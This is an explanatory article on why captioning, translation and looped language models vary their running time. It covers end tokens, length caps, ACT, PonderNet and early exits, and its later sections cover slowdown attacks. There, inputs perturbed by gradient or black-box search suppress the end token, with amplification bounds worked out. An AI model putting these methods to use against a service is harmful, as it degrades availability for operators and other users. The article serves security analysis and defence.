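# Variable running time in captioning, translation and other sequence models, and the security problems it creates

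## How captioning and translation models decide when to stop

Some machine-learning models take longer over one input than over another of the same size. An image captioner, which writes a sentence describing a photograph, needs more time for a picture that calls for a long sentence. Translation programs and chatbots behave the same way. Any design in which the amount of computation depends on the content of the input as well as its size is called adaptive computation. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, puts every picture of a given size through the same layers and does the same arithmetic for a blank wall as for a crowded street.

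Variable running time saves computation on easy inputs, but it also creates security problems because whoever chooses the input has some control over how much computation the model does. The mechanism is simple in captioning and translation models. They produce one word at a time in a loop, so the amount of computation depends mostly on how many times the loop runs.

### The encoder, the decoder and the end token

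Software first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on captioning models, used vocabularies of 2,633 and 11,569 tokens.

The standard design dates from 2014. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each step. The first network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length. The second, the decoder, turns that list into a new sentence, which may be longer or shorter than the source. Later that year, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, replaced the text encoder with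 an image-recognition network and kept the decoder to write captions.

The decoder generates text one token at a time. It starts from the encoder's output and a special start token. Each run of the decoder, or decoder call, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, feeds it back in and runs the decoder again. The calls for one sentence have to happen in order because each call needs the token picked after the previous one.

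The model's vocabulary includes an end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence", and generation stops when it appears. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) uses the example "she went home", where the end token comes fourth, so the sentence has three words. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) explains that attaching the token to every sentence lets the model define a probability distribution over sequences of every possible length. During training, the model gets human sentences with the end token in place, and its weights are adjusted to make each token, including the end token, more probable in its position. A captioner therefore learns where to stop in the same way that it learns which noun tends to follow "a red", and the training objective doesn't account for time or energy.

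Generation can also stop at a length cap, a preset number of output tokens at which the loop halts whether or not the sentence is finished. Vinyals and his co-authors let generation run until it produces the end token or reaches this cap.

How the software picks a token matters a little for counting calls. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a given input always produces the same output. Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use this to define output length exactly. If y_t is the token at step t, the length for input x is

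ℓ(x) = the smallest t for which y_t is the end token.

Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output length can differ between two runs on the same input. Beam search keeps the k best partial sentences and extends all of them at every step, which multiplies the work per word. Vinyals and colleagues used k = 20 and found that greedy decoding scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human captions.

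### What a decoder call costs

Latency is the time between a request and its finished answer. Throughput is the amount of work a machine completes per second across all its requests, usually counted in tokens. The two conflict when a server processes requests in batches. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* that larger batches raise throughput, with diminishing gains, while latency keeps growing. Energy, measured in joules, is the hardware's power draw multiplied by how long it runs.

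Published latency figures can understate how long a user waits. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) defines latency per request as total generation time divided by the number of requests in the batch. That is a fair measure of the machine's efficiency, but a user whose request shares a batch with fifteen others waits for the whole run, not a sixteenth of it.

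Chen and his co-authors show how far the number of calls can vary, using reference captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. One photograph carries the caption "cheerleaders perform". Another carries a long sentence about a man in a green sweatshirt holding up money on a busy sidewalk. The lengths correspond to 2 and 37 decoder calls. People wrote these captions, so the figures are what a captioner would need in order to reproduce them. (Strictly, the two-word caption takes three calls, because the end token needs one of its own.)

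In some conditions, eighteen times as many calls use nearly eighteen times as much energy. A language model can process all its input tokens in parallel, but it has to generate output tokens one at a time. Wang and colleagues measured energy use above the idle level on a single A100, a data-centre processor. When they held the output at 256 tokens and lengthened the input from 16 tokens to 2,048, energy use stayed near 440 joules. When they varied the output length instead, energy use rose almost exactly linearly, by about 1.72 joules per token.

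The line does not always start so close to zero. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, write the energy of a run with N output tokens as

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step,

where the fixed part covers reading the input and setting up. They ran a small model on 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and raised the output from 10 tokens to 512. Energy for the batch went from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. That is fifty times the output for five times the energy, and the two figures together imply that the fixed part made up over nine-tenths of the shorter run. The A100 result looks contradictory but comes from a different mix of work, with at most 2,048 tokens going in and 256 coming out. Ten tokens of output after 4,000 tokens of input is almost all reading. For a captioner the fixed part includes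 encoding the picture, so a caption of 37 calls costs less than eighteen times a caption of 2.

Long outputs push the other way. Most current language models are Transformers, in which each new token draws on stored data about every earlier token. This store is the KV cache, and it grows by one entry per token, so later calls have more to read. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the total number of reads for an input of T_in tokens and an output of T_out tokens as

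T_out × T_in + T_out × (T_out − 1) / 2.

With 100 tokens of input, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens of output multiplies the reads by forty. The arithmetic inside the model grows only tenfold, but it usually dominates at moderate lengths, so the measured line looks straight. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured outputs of up to 2,000 tokens and found that energy per token rose during generation in every model tested, by amounts that differed between models. Counting decoder calls is therefore a good guide to latency and energy for outputs the length of a caption or a translated sentence, but it overstates how much they grow, in relative terms, from a very short output to a moderate one, and understates them for a very long one.

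### Why operators set generous caps

Operators do not simply put a low cap on the loop because correct answers vary widely in length. For another MS-COCO photograph, of a truck race, one person wrote a two-word caption and another wrote sixteen words. Both captions are acceptable. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the instructions to the writers, which asked for at least eight words, so the two-word captions are exceptions. But the instructions also asked writers to describe all the important parts of the scene and none of the unimportant details, and people will disagree about what is important. The collection has about five captions per training image, so a model trained on it learns from captions that reflect this disagreement.

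The right caption length for an image can't be computed in advance, so developers usually set one cap for all images, above the length of the longest caption in the training data. In the *NICGSlowDown* experiments, the longest training caption had 53 tokens and the cap was 60.

The length of a translation is also hard to predict. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured sentence lengths in a large collection of translated United Nations documents. Among Chinese–Russian pairs, the median Russian sentence had 42 tokens and the longest had 180, so a cap of 42 would cut off about half of the translations. Source length is only a loose guide, since the ratio between the two lengths in those pairs ranged from 0.62 to 13.75.

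The researchers also collected the configuration files of 20,543 public models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Length caps ranged from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and by their count 63.44% of models had a cap above 300. The software also allows a limit on computation time, but none of the files set one because, according to the study, a sensible time limit depends on the hardware. Operators keep the length cap high mainly as a safeguard against endless loops. On ordinary inputs, the model produces the end token long before it reaches the cap, so a high cap adds no running time.

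### A toy model of stopping

A small calculation shows how much rests on that last point. Suppose that the end token has the same probability p at every step, whatever came before, and that the cap is M. The first call always happens. The k-th call happens only if none of the previous k − 1 calls produced the end token, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = M gives the expected number of calls:

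1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(M−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p.

The table works this out for a cap of 60, as in the captioning experiments, and for a cap of 300.

| End-token probability p | Expected calls, cap 60 | Runs that hit the cap of 60 without an end token | Expected calls, cap 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.2% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 35.1 | 30% | 49.9 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 | 94% | 259.3 |
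| approaching 0 | 60 | 100% | 300 |

At p = 0.1 the two caps give indistinguishable running times, so an operator who looks only at ordinary traffic has no reason to prefer the lower one. As p approaches zero, the cap alone determines the running time. An input that suppresses the end token takes six times as long as an ordinary one under the lower cap and thirty times as long under the higher one.

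Real stopping probabilities change from step to step. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a captioner takes six steps and the end token has probability 0.00 at each of the first four, then 0.09, then 0.91. A constant probability with the same average length would instead end one caption in six after a single call. The formula can easily account for changing probabilities if (1 − p)^(k−1) becomes the product of the separate probabilities of continuing, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_{k−1}). It is harder to account for the fact that each probability depends on the tokens already chosen. The end token is likely when the sentence has reached a natural close, but not when the model has just produced "in front of". A change to the input that alters an early word can therefore change the probability of stopping at every later step.

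Greedy decoding does not sample at random. It always picks the most probable token, so the loop stops only when that is the end token, and the 0.09 at the fifth step of the example had no effect. An input can keep such a model running up to the cap if at every step some other token is more probable than the end token, even when the end token's probability is well above zero.

### Changing the input, with and without the model's weights

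A perturbation is a small change to an input, usually one that a person would overlook or consider harmless. For images, *Knowing When to Stop* scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 and allows each to change by at most δ. For text, Wang and colleagues keep the sentence the same length and replace at most a fraction δ of its tokens, rounded up, so δ = 0.3 allows three changes in a ten-token sentence. *LLMEffiChecker* alters one to three characters or tokens.

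Inputs that delay the end token are easier to find for images than for text. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and use the gradient to work out which direction makes the end token less likely. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and replacing one may change the meaning of the sentence, which a reader is more likely to notice.

What the person making the change can see also matters. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. The gradients describe how the output would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing the outputs. This still reveals the output's length, which is a close proxy for the number of decoder calls. Feng and colleagues could find the influential words of a sentence without gradients by deleting one token at a time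 and observing how the output length changed.

### The same rule in newer models

Many recent systems have no separate encoder. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chat, one network processes the prompt and then continues it token by token. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, commonly convert the image into token-like vectors and place them before the text. The stopping rule is the same in these models. Feng and colleagues describe both designs with the same loop, which runs until the model produces the end token or the output reaches the cap. In a chat model, the end token marks the end of the reply rather than the end of a sentence.

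In Hugging Face's library, the maximum length for a decoder-only model includes the prompt and defaults to 20 tokens. A longer prompt uses up the whole limit before the model produces a word, so developers have to raise it to get any answer. The number of calls is still the main thing that varies between inputs in these models, whereas some other networks learn to vary the amount of computation within a single call.

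## Models that learn how much to compute

Networks with learned halting vary how much computation they do for each token, or for the whole input if they don't generate text. Besides its answer, such a network outputs a number that determines whether the software continues computing. The network learns to produce this number during training, as it learns to produce its answer.

A model may have learned halting without variable output length, or the other way round. An image classifier with learned halting writes no text, yet it can run more layers on one photograph than on another of the same size. A standard translation model runs every layer for every token, and only the number of tokens changes. (Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, also vary the number of tokens.) If a model does both, and makes d_t passes through its layers for token t of an output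 of length ℓ, the total work is about

d_1 + d_2 + … + d_ℓ passes.

The length cap limits the number of tokens, and the network's maximum depth limits the number of passes per token. With a cap of 60 tokens and at most 4 passes per token, no input can cause more than 240 passes.

### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes the mechanism that most later designs adapt. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once for each item in a sequence. With Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), it can update its state several times before moving to the next item. A binary flag marks the first update on each item so that the network can distinguish a new item from another update on the same one.

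After update n, a small added unit turns the network's state into a halting score h_n between 0 and 1. The software keeps a running total of the scores and stops when the total reaches a threshold just below 1:

N = the smallest n for which h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n ≥ 1 − ε.

Graves used ε = 0.01. A halting score can approach 1 but never reach it, so with a threshold of exactly 1 every item would need at least two updates.

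The remainder R is the part of 1 that the scores before the last one leave over:

R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_{N−1}).

The last score is replaced by 1 minus the sum of the earlier scores, so that the N numbers add up to 1 and can serve as weights. The network's output is the weighted average of its N intermediate outputs, and the state it carries to the next item is averaged in the same way.

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total goes 0.1, 0.4, 1.1 and passes 0.99 at the third update, so the model stops there and N = 3. The first two scores leave a remainder of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which replaces 0.7 as the third weight. The output is 0.1 y_1 + 0.3 y_2 + 0.6 y_3, where y_n is the output after update n.

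The averaging makes it possible to train the halting scores. If the output were simply y_3, a slight change in a halting score would leave it unchanged, and the gradient could not be used to tell whether to raise or lower the score. With the weighted average, a change in either of the first two scores changes the output. Averaging assumes that a blend of several intermediate states is itself a meaningful state. Graves gives some reasons to believe this and notes that after enough training nearly all the weight tends to settle on one update anyway.

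Nothing so far gives the network a reason to stop early. Graves expected that a network without any constraint would go on for as long as possible, so he added a charge for computation. The ponder cost of one item is

ρ = N + R,

which comes to 3.6 in the example. Training then minimises the prediction error plus τ times the sum of the ponder costs over the sequence. The number τ is the time penalty, and it fixes how much accuracy an extra update must bring to be worth its cost.

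The formula includes the remainder, R, because N alone would be useless for training. N is a whole number, so a tiny change in a score almost always leaves it unchanged. But raising either of the first two scores by 0.01 lowers R, and therefore the ponder cost, by 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes the early scores up until the running total crosses the threshold one update sooner. Since R is never negative, the ponder cost is never less than the true number of updates.

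Graves also put a hard limit M on N, much like the cap on a translation model's output length. M was 100 in most of his experiments and 20 in one where some networks took very long early in training. In the trained networks, N was far below M.

### What the extra steps went on

Graves tested ACT on problems that vary in difficulty but not in input size. In the parity task, the input is always 64 numbers. Between 1 and 64 of them are +1 or −1, the rest are zero, and the network must determine whether the number of +1s is odd. Networks without ACT got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less had a mean error below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries.

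The number of updates did not always follow difficulty. In a task that chained logic gates together, some networks took more than ten updates to evaluate a single gate. In a sorting task, ACT cut the error from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks with ACT did roughly nine times as much computation as networks without it. ACT barely improved accuracy when the task was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks used more updates at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops, but no extra updates on random ID numbers, which are as hard to predict as anything in the text. Graves's explanation is that more computation could not have improved those predictions. So the number of updates reflects where extra computation improved results during training, and a person may guess it wrongly from the input.

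Results with ACT depend heavily on the time penalty τ, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, used ACT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that the best τ depended on the encoder. Their model scored 82.7% when it took five steps on average, and 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% when they forced it to take 2, 4 and 8 steps. This comparison favours the adaptive version because the model had trained with halting switched on. A simpler model without repeated steps scored 83.8% in their reimplementation.

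### The jump in the ponder cost, and PonderNet

The ponder cost is flawed because it is discontinuous. Graves described it as smooth in an early version of his paper, and several colleagues pointed out the mistake.

If the scores are again 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 and only the third is lowered, the cost N + R stays at 3.6 as long as that score is at least 0.59, because the running total still reaches 0.99 at the third update. At 0.58 the total after three updates is only 0.98, so a fourth update has to run. If its score is at least 0.01, it is the last update, the remainder is 0.02 and the cost jumps to 4.02. The gradient of the cost with respect to the third score is zero right up to the jump, so it gives no indication that the jump is near. Graves ignored this problem and treated N as a constant during training, which worked well enough in practice.

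Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, observed that the jumps in ACT's objective rule out some training techniques that need a continuous one. They treated the number of steps as a random quantity with a prior, a probability distribution chosen in advance, that favours small numbers. Their image networks matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy, and after training could simply stop at the first step whose halting probability exceeded 0.5.

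Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, also rebuilt halting on probability. At step n their network outputs λ_n, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped before. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is then

p_n = λ_n × (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_{n−1}).

The arithmetic is the same as for the end token in a captioner, with steps in place of words. If the three λs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and step 4 is the last one allowed, step 4 gets the remaining probability. The four steps then have probabilities of 0.1, 0.27, 0.441 and 0.189, and the expected number of steps is 2.72. Lowering λ_3 from 0.59 to 0.58, the same change that raised the ponder cost by 0.42, raises the expected number of steps only from 2.788 to 2.795.

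Training minimises

p_1 × error_1 + p_2 × error_2 + … + β × KL(p, prior),

where error_n is the error of the prediction made at step n. The KL divergence in the last term measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its weight. The prior is geometric, which means that it stops with the same probability λ_p at every step and takes 1/λ_p steps on average. A developer who expects about ten steps sets λ_p to 0.1. That is easier to interpret than τ, and it also seems to matter less if the guess is wrong. On the parity task a prior of ten steps led to a network that used about three, and only a prior of roughly one step made training fail.

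PonderNet averages errors, whereas ACT averages outputs. Graves had considered treating ACT's scores as stopping probabilities and penalizing the expected number of steps. Networks trained that way kept the penalty low by putting almost all of the probability on the first step, then made the output of a much later step so large that it dominated the average. Inflating an output doesn't help in PonderNet, because training scores each step's prediction separately before averaging the errors.

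At inference, PonderNet stops at each step n with probability λ_n, so the same input can take different amounts of time on two runs. The developer can set a maximum number of steps. Without one, the model would run for a very long time on an input for which every λ_n is close to zero.

Banino and colleagues report that PonderNet solved all 20 question-answering tasks in the bAbI set in 1,658 steps, while a comparable network with ACT needed 10,161. They also trained networks on parity problems with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and increased its number of steps from about three to about five, while ACT did no better than chance.

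### Halting at each point of an image

Much of a photograph is often sky or wall. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) describes an image network that can stop at different depths in different parts of an image. A residual network is a stack of units, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. The paper's base network, ResNet-101, has 33 units in four blocks.

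They first applied ACT to each block as a whole, treating each unit as one of Graves's updates. Then they gave every position in the image its own running total of halting scores. When a position's total reaches the threshold, its values carry over unchanged while its neighbours continue, and the block ends when every position has halted. The last unit of a block always has a halting score of 1, so the number of steps can't exceed the number of units.

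On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, one network that stopped computing on the whole image at once reached 75.05% accuracy, while a fixed network trained at about the same average depth reached 75.69%. The version with a score for each position matched its fixed counterpart (75.61% against 75.57%) and was more accurate on images larger than those in training. The benefit was clearer in object detection, where images are large and mostly background. On MS-COCO photographs, the full network scored 29.2 on the usual accuracy measure. One setting of the adaptive network scored 29.0 using an average of 72% of the full network's arithmetic, and another scored 27.6 using 56%.

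The first of those averages had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points across images, so the amount of computation varied somewhat from image to image. Even an image that kept every position active to the end would need only about 1.8 times the average computation.

### Early exits

A network can also stop early without a halting score. In early exit, it returns an answer from an intermediate layer once the prediction there is confident enough. BranchyNet (Teerapittayanon and colleagues, 2016) attaches extra classifiers partway up an image network and, as Figurnov and colleagues describe it, stops computing as soon as the entropy of one of these classifiers' predictions falls below a threshold. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible answers, is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. With two classes and natural logarithms,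 probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.056, and an even split gives 0.69. With a threshold of 0.1, the network would stop at the first prediction but continue to deeper layers after the second.

The operator can move this threshold after training to trade accuracy for speed, whereas changing τ in ACT requires retraining. If an input doesn't meet the threshold at any intermediate classifier, it runs through the whole network and uses the maximum computation.

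Entropy is a better exit signal for classification than for text generation, where it is naturally high. After "the weather today is", many next words are reasonable, so the probabilities stay spread out even if more layers would change nothing. For this reason, *TIDE* (2026), a method for language models, does not use entropy and instead trains small networks to detect whether a token's internal state has settled. *ADEPT* (2026) treats the choice of exit as a sequence of decisions with rewards, and reports savings of up to 25% of computation in language modelling and fourfold speed-ups in classification.

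### Decoders that vary their depth

With early exit inside a decoder, each token of a translation or reply can use a different number of layers. The Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018) applies one block of layers repeatedly and uses ACT to decide how many times. This is the network that took 10,161 steps on bAbI. The Depth-Adaptive Transformer (Elbayad and colleagues, 2020) and CALM (Schuster and colleagues, 2022) use early exit. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) groups both with methods that exit sooner when a token is easy to predict.

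Decoders face a difficulty that image classifiers do not. To compute token 20 at layer 12, a Transformer reads the entries that tokens 1 to 19 left in the KV cache at layer 12. If token 7 exited after layer 5, it left no entry there. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, reviews the known ways round this and finds that each gives something up:

- CALM copies the state of the exited token upward to stand in for the missing entries, which are then only approximations.
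- SkipDecode sets the exit layer by a token's position in the text, which keeps the cache correct, but the depth no longer depends on the content.
- LayerSkip uses the early exit only for a draft and checks it with the full model, as in speculative decoding, so every layer runs in the end.

Doing less arithmetic may also fail to save time. Logan cites *TIDE*'s results, in which 98% to 99% of tokens exited early but the running time fell by less than 10%. When a server batches requests, tokens exit at different layers, leaving gaps in the batch that the hardware can't easily fill.

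### Looped language models, 2025–2026

Recent work has returned to the Universal Transformer's idea of reusing one block of layers. Logan points out that because every loop uses the same weights, a token on its first loop can share a batch with a token on its third. In principle, the server can therefore fill the batch slots left by tokens that finish early.

Not all looped models are adaptive. The 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn (Geiping and colleagues, 2025) was trained with a randomly varying number of loops so that it works at many depths, but the person running it normally sets one depth for all tokens.

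Mixture-of-Recursions gives each token its own number of loops. In its main design, a small router ranks the tokens before each loop and passes on only the top share. With three loops, all tokens take the first, two-thirds take the second and one-third take the third. The content of a training text therefore affects which tokens get more loops, but not the total work. During generation, the model cannot rank a token against others it has not yet written, so the router has to learn to score each token alone, and the total work is no longer guaranteed to stay fixed.

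Bae and colleagues measured up to 2.06 times the throughput of an ordinary Transformer, with a slight loss of quality. They used a four-loop model built on a 360-million-parameter design and ran it at its largest batch size. They suggest that more important words get more loops, but their example supports this only loosely. "People" and "Drugs" get three loops, but "and" gets two and moderately important words get only one.

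Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is larger and was trained on far more text, 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two sizes have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop at most four times. After each loop an exit gate outputs a stopping probability, as in PonderNet. Ouro exits at the first loop where the cumulative probability of having stopped reaches a threshold q, instead of drawing random numbers. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 after the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities for the four loops are 0.1, 0.37, 0.811 and 1. A threshold of 0.3 stops this token after two loops, 0.5 after three and 0.9 after four.

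Zhu and colleagues had to prevent a collapse in training, in which every token ends up using all four loops. Deeper loops predict a little better, so the gate gives them more probability. They then get more of the training signal, improve further and gain still more probability. To counteract this, Zhu and colleagues used a uniform prior, which favours no particular depth, whereas PonderNet's geometric prior favours early stopping. In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate to continue when another loop would reduce the prediction error by more than a small amount.

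A year later, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that Ouro's early exit saves no computation in practice. Each loop has its own KV cache entries, and later tokens may need any of them, so Ouro's software runs all four loops for every token, even when it takes the answer from an earlier one. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that Ouro's developers got only limited gains from reinforcement learning after the main training, which they attributed partly to fast generation software that assumes a fixed depth.

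The exits also adapt less than the design suggests. Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens stopped at loop 2 or 3, usually at the same loop as the token before. They attribute this to the prior, which Ouro's training applies to each token separately, pushing easy and hard tokens towards the same distribution of depths. They propose applying the prior to the average over a batch, so that individual tokens can differ as long as the whole batch has the intended distribution.

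When a later token needs a cache entry that an exited token never computed, the method substitutes the exited token's deepest existing entry. This works on the released Ouro models without retraining. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version averaged 2.83 loops per generated token and scored 62.3% over six benchmarks, against 62.1% with all four loops. The smaller model without reasoning training averaged 3.05 loops and scored 62.9% on a different set of tests, against 64.2% with all four.

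Letting a few tokens use more loops raises the score more than the average loop count suggests. The reasoning model scored 48.9% with exactly two loops for every token and 58.4% with a low threshold, which gave an average of 2.24 loops. An input that forced all four loops on every token would use about 1.4 times the average of 2.83 loops. Suppressing the end token can cause a much larger increase, thirtyfold, when the length cap is generous.

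Other savings reported in 2026 are of similar size or smaller. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate gate for each loop. Once the gate's output for a token drops below a tiny threshold, the model permanently stops updating that token, and later loops reuse its cache entries. They claim about 10% less computation, but their table shows a saving of 5% to 8%, with 3.7 to 3.8 times the computation of an ordinary model, against 4 times without halting. The saving is probably small partly because training penalises only the lowest tenth of gate values.

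Models may not need to learn when to halt. Logan trained a small looped model with random depths and no halting unit. When running the model, he compared its prediction for each token after every loop with its prediction from the previous loop, and stopped when the two were nearly identical. (*Looped World Models* (2026) lists a related rule by Pappone and colleagues, based on how the rate of change itself changes.) Half of the tokens had settled by loop 6, and about a tenth were still changing at loop 8. The stopping rule matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94, which is 38% fewer. A router he trained to predict when a token would settle needed 7.99 loops, so it saved almost nothing.

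These results come from one training run of one small model, and the 38% refers to the number of loops. Logan's test software ran every loop and discarded the surplus, so the measured time saving was zero. He estimates that perfect batching would make the model about 1.5 times as fast.

The table sets these designs beside the captioners and translators that stop at an end token.

| Design | What varies | What decides it | Hard maximum |
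|---|---|---|---|
| Captioners and translators | Decoder calls per output | The end token | Yes, the length cap |
| ACT, including the Universal Transformer | Steps per item or token | Running total of halting scores | Optional; 100 in most of Graves's experiments |
| PonderNet | Steps per input | A random draw with learned stopping probabilities | Optional |
| Spatially adaptive ACT | Units per image position | Running total of halting scores at that position | Yes, the units in each block |
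| BranchyNet | Layers per image | Entropy of an intermediate prediction | Yes, the full stack |
| Depth-Adaptive Transformer, CALM | Decoder layers per token | A test of whether the token is easy to predict | Yes, the full stack |
| Huginn | Loops, the same for all tokens | Normally the operator | Yes, the number chosen |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | Loops per token | A trained router | Yes, 2 to 4 loops in the experiments |
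| Ouro | Loops per token | Accumulated exit probability against a threshold | Yes, 4 loops |
| AdaPonderLM | Loops per token | A trained gate for each loop | Yes, a preset number of loops |
| Logan's convergence rule | Loops per token | Change in the prediction between loops | Yes, a preset number of loops |

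## Why running time is a matter of security

A slow answer is usually only a nuisance, but it becomes a security problem when one person can cause the delay on purpose and someone else has to bear it. Security engineers try to protect a computer system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *availability* in its glossary as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". A translator that delivers a perfect translation ten minutes late therefore fails on availability, even though its integrity is intact.

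In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classifies slowdown attacks, which it calls energy-latency attacks, as attacks on availability, and notes that they need only black-box access.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

Operators buy hardware for the traffic they expect, so they plan for the average case, which is the mean amount of work over ordinary inputs. The worst case is the most work that any input of a given size can require. A large gap between the two can be harmless when demanding requests arrive by chance. If one request in a thousand takes 600 units of work and the rest take 10, the average is 10.6, and a server sized for that will run well. But someone who knows how to make demanding requests can send nothing else, which raises the average to 600.

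### The argument in four premises

The case for treating variable running time as a security problem rests on four premises:

1. Inputs of equal size can cost a model very different amounts of computation.
2. An outsider can find or make the costly ones.
3. The cost falls on someone other than the sender.
4. The limits that operators ordinarily set do not contain it.

If all four premises hold, an outsider can harm a service or its users just by sending valid inputs. Captioning gives some support to the first premise, since one photograph may need 2 decoder calls and another of the same size may need 37.

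The second premise could still be false if running time varied in ways that nobody could predict from outside, or if finding a slow input took more computation than the input wasted.

Whether slow inputs harm anyone besides the sender depends on who runs the model and how they charge for it. A person who feeds slow inputs to a model on their own laptop harms nobody else. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sponge Examples* that cloud providers know their average efficiency well enough to charge per query instead of by energy used. The sender then pays the same however much energy a query uses. Charging per output token passes more of the cost back to the sender, but it doesn't help other users who are waiting.

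Operators commonly limit the number of requests per user and set a length cap. A limit of ten requests a minute allows ten requests that need little computation or ten that need a great deal, so Shumailov and colleagues argue that rate limits alone do not protect a model's availability. The length cap does limit the work per request, but whether the fourth premise holds depends on how low the cap is.

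All four are matters of degree. A cost difference of 3% satisfies the first premise on paper and would rarely worry an operator.

### The objection from ordinary software

Programmers have long known about worst-case inputs. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed how to trigger the worst case in common data structures. A hash table, for example, stores each item in one of many slots, chosen by a formula called the hash function. Finding an item normally takes a comparison or two. If every item lands in the same slot, the program has to search through all of them, and filling a table with 10,000 such items can take about 50 million comparisons.

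Crosby and Wallach used attacks of this type against Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. With less data than a dial-up modem can carry, they used up the server's whole processor, and after six minutes it was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a guide for programmers, lists regular expressions and sorting routines as also vulnerable. Quicksort normally takes about n log n steps to sort n items, but in the worst case it takes n², which is about 50,000 times as many for a million items.

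Remedies for slowdown attacks on ordinary programs may not work for models. The usual reason given is that a model's stopping rule is learned, so its worst case can't be read from the code. A programmer can inspect a hash function, work out which inputs collide and replace it. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, a defence backed by a proof, in which the program picks its hash function at random so that an attacker can't prepare collisions in advance. A captioner's code shows only that the loop runs until it produces the end token or reaches the length cap. Which photographs suppress the end token depends on millions of learned weights, which an operator can't swap for a random set.

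If we take the code's upper bound on running time seriously, I would accept that reply only in part, because the length cap and the number of layers are both visible in the code.

Reading the code is not enough to tell which inputs reach that bound, or how hard they are to find. Some of a language model's computation also happens in ordinary code, such as the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens using a fixed dictionary. Shumailov and colleagues note that anyone who has the dictionary can work out the worst token sequences directly.

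### Amplification and its bound

Amplification is the cost of processing the attack input divided by the cost of an ordinary input of the same kind:

A = C_attack / C_ordinary.

The cost may be time, energy or decoder calls, and the same input can have a different amplification for each. For decoder calls, the length cap gives a bound. Let M be the cap and L the ordinary output length, both in tokens. No input can cause more than M calls, and an ordinary one causes L, so

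A ≤ M / L.

The median Russian sentence in Feng and colleagues' data is 42 tokens long. For a sentence of that length, a cap of 300 tokens limits amplification to a factor of 7.1, while a cap of 16,896 tokens, the highest they found, would allow a factor of about 400.

The fixed cost of reading the input usually keeps the amplification in energy and time below M / L, except when outputs are very long. If that cost is F and each call costs c, then

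A = (F + cM) / (F + cL).

Suppose F equals the energy of 40 calls, L is 10 and M is 300. The number of calls can then grow by a factor of at most 300/10 = 30, but energy use can grow by a factor of only (40 + 300)/(40 + 10) = 6.8.

If the model also varies its depth, the bound is multiplied by the maximum depth divided by the ordinary depth. For Ouro this ratio is about 1.4, so with an output thirty times longer, the bound is about 42.

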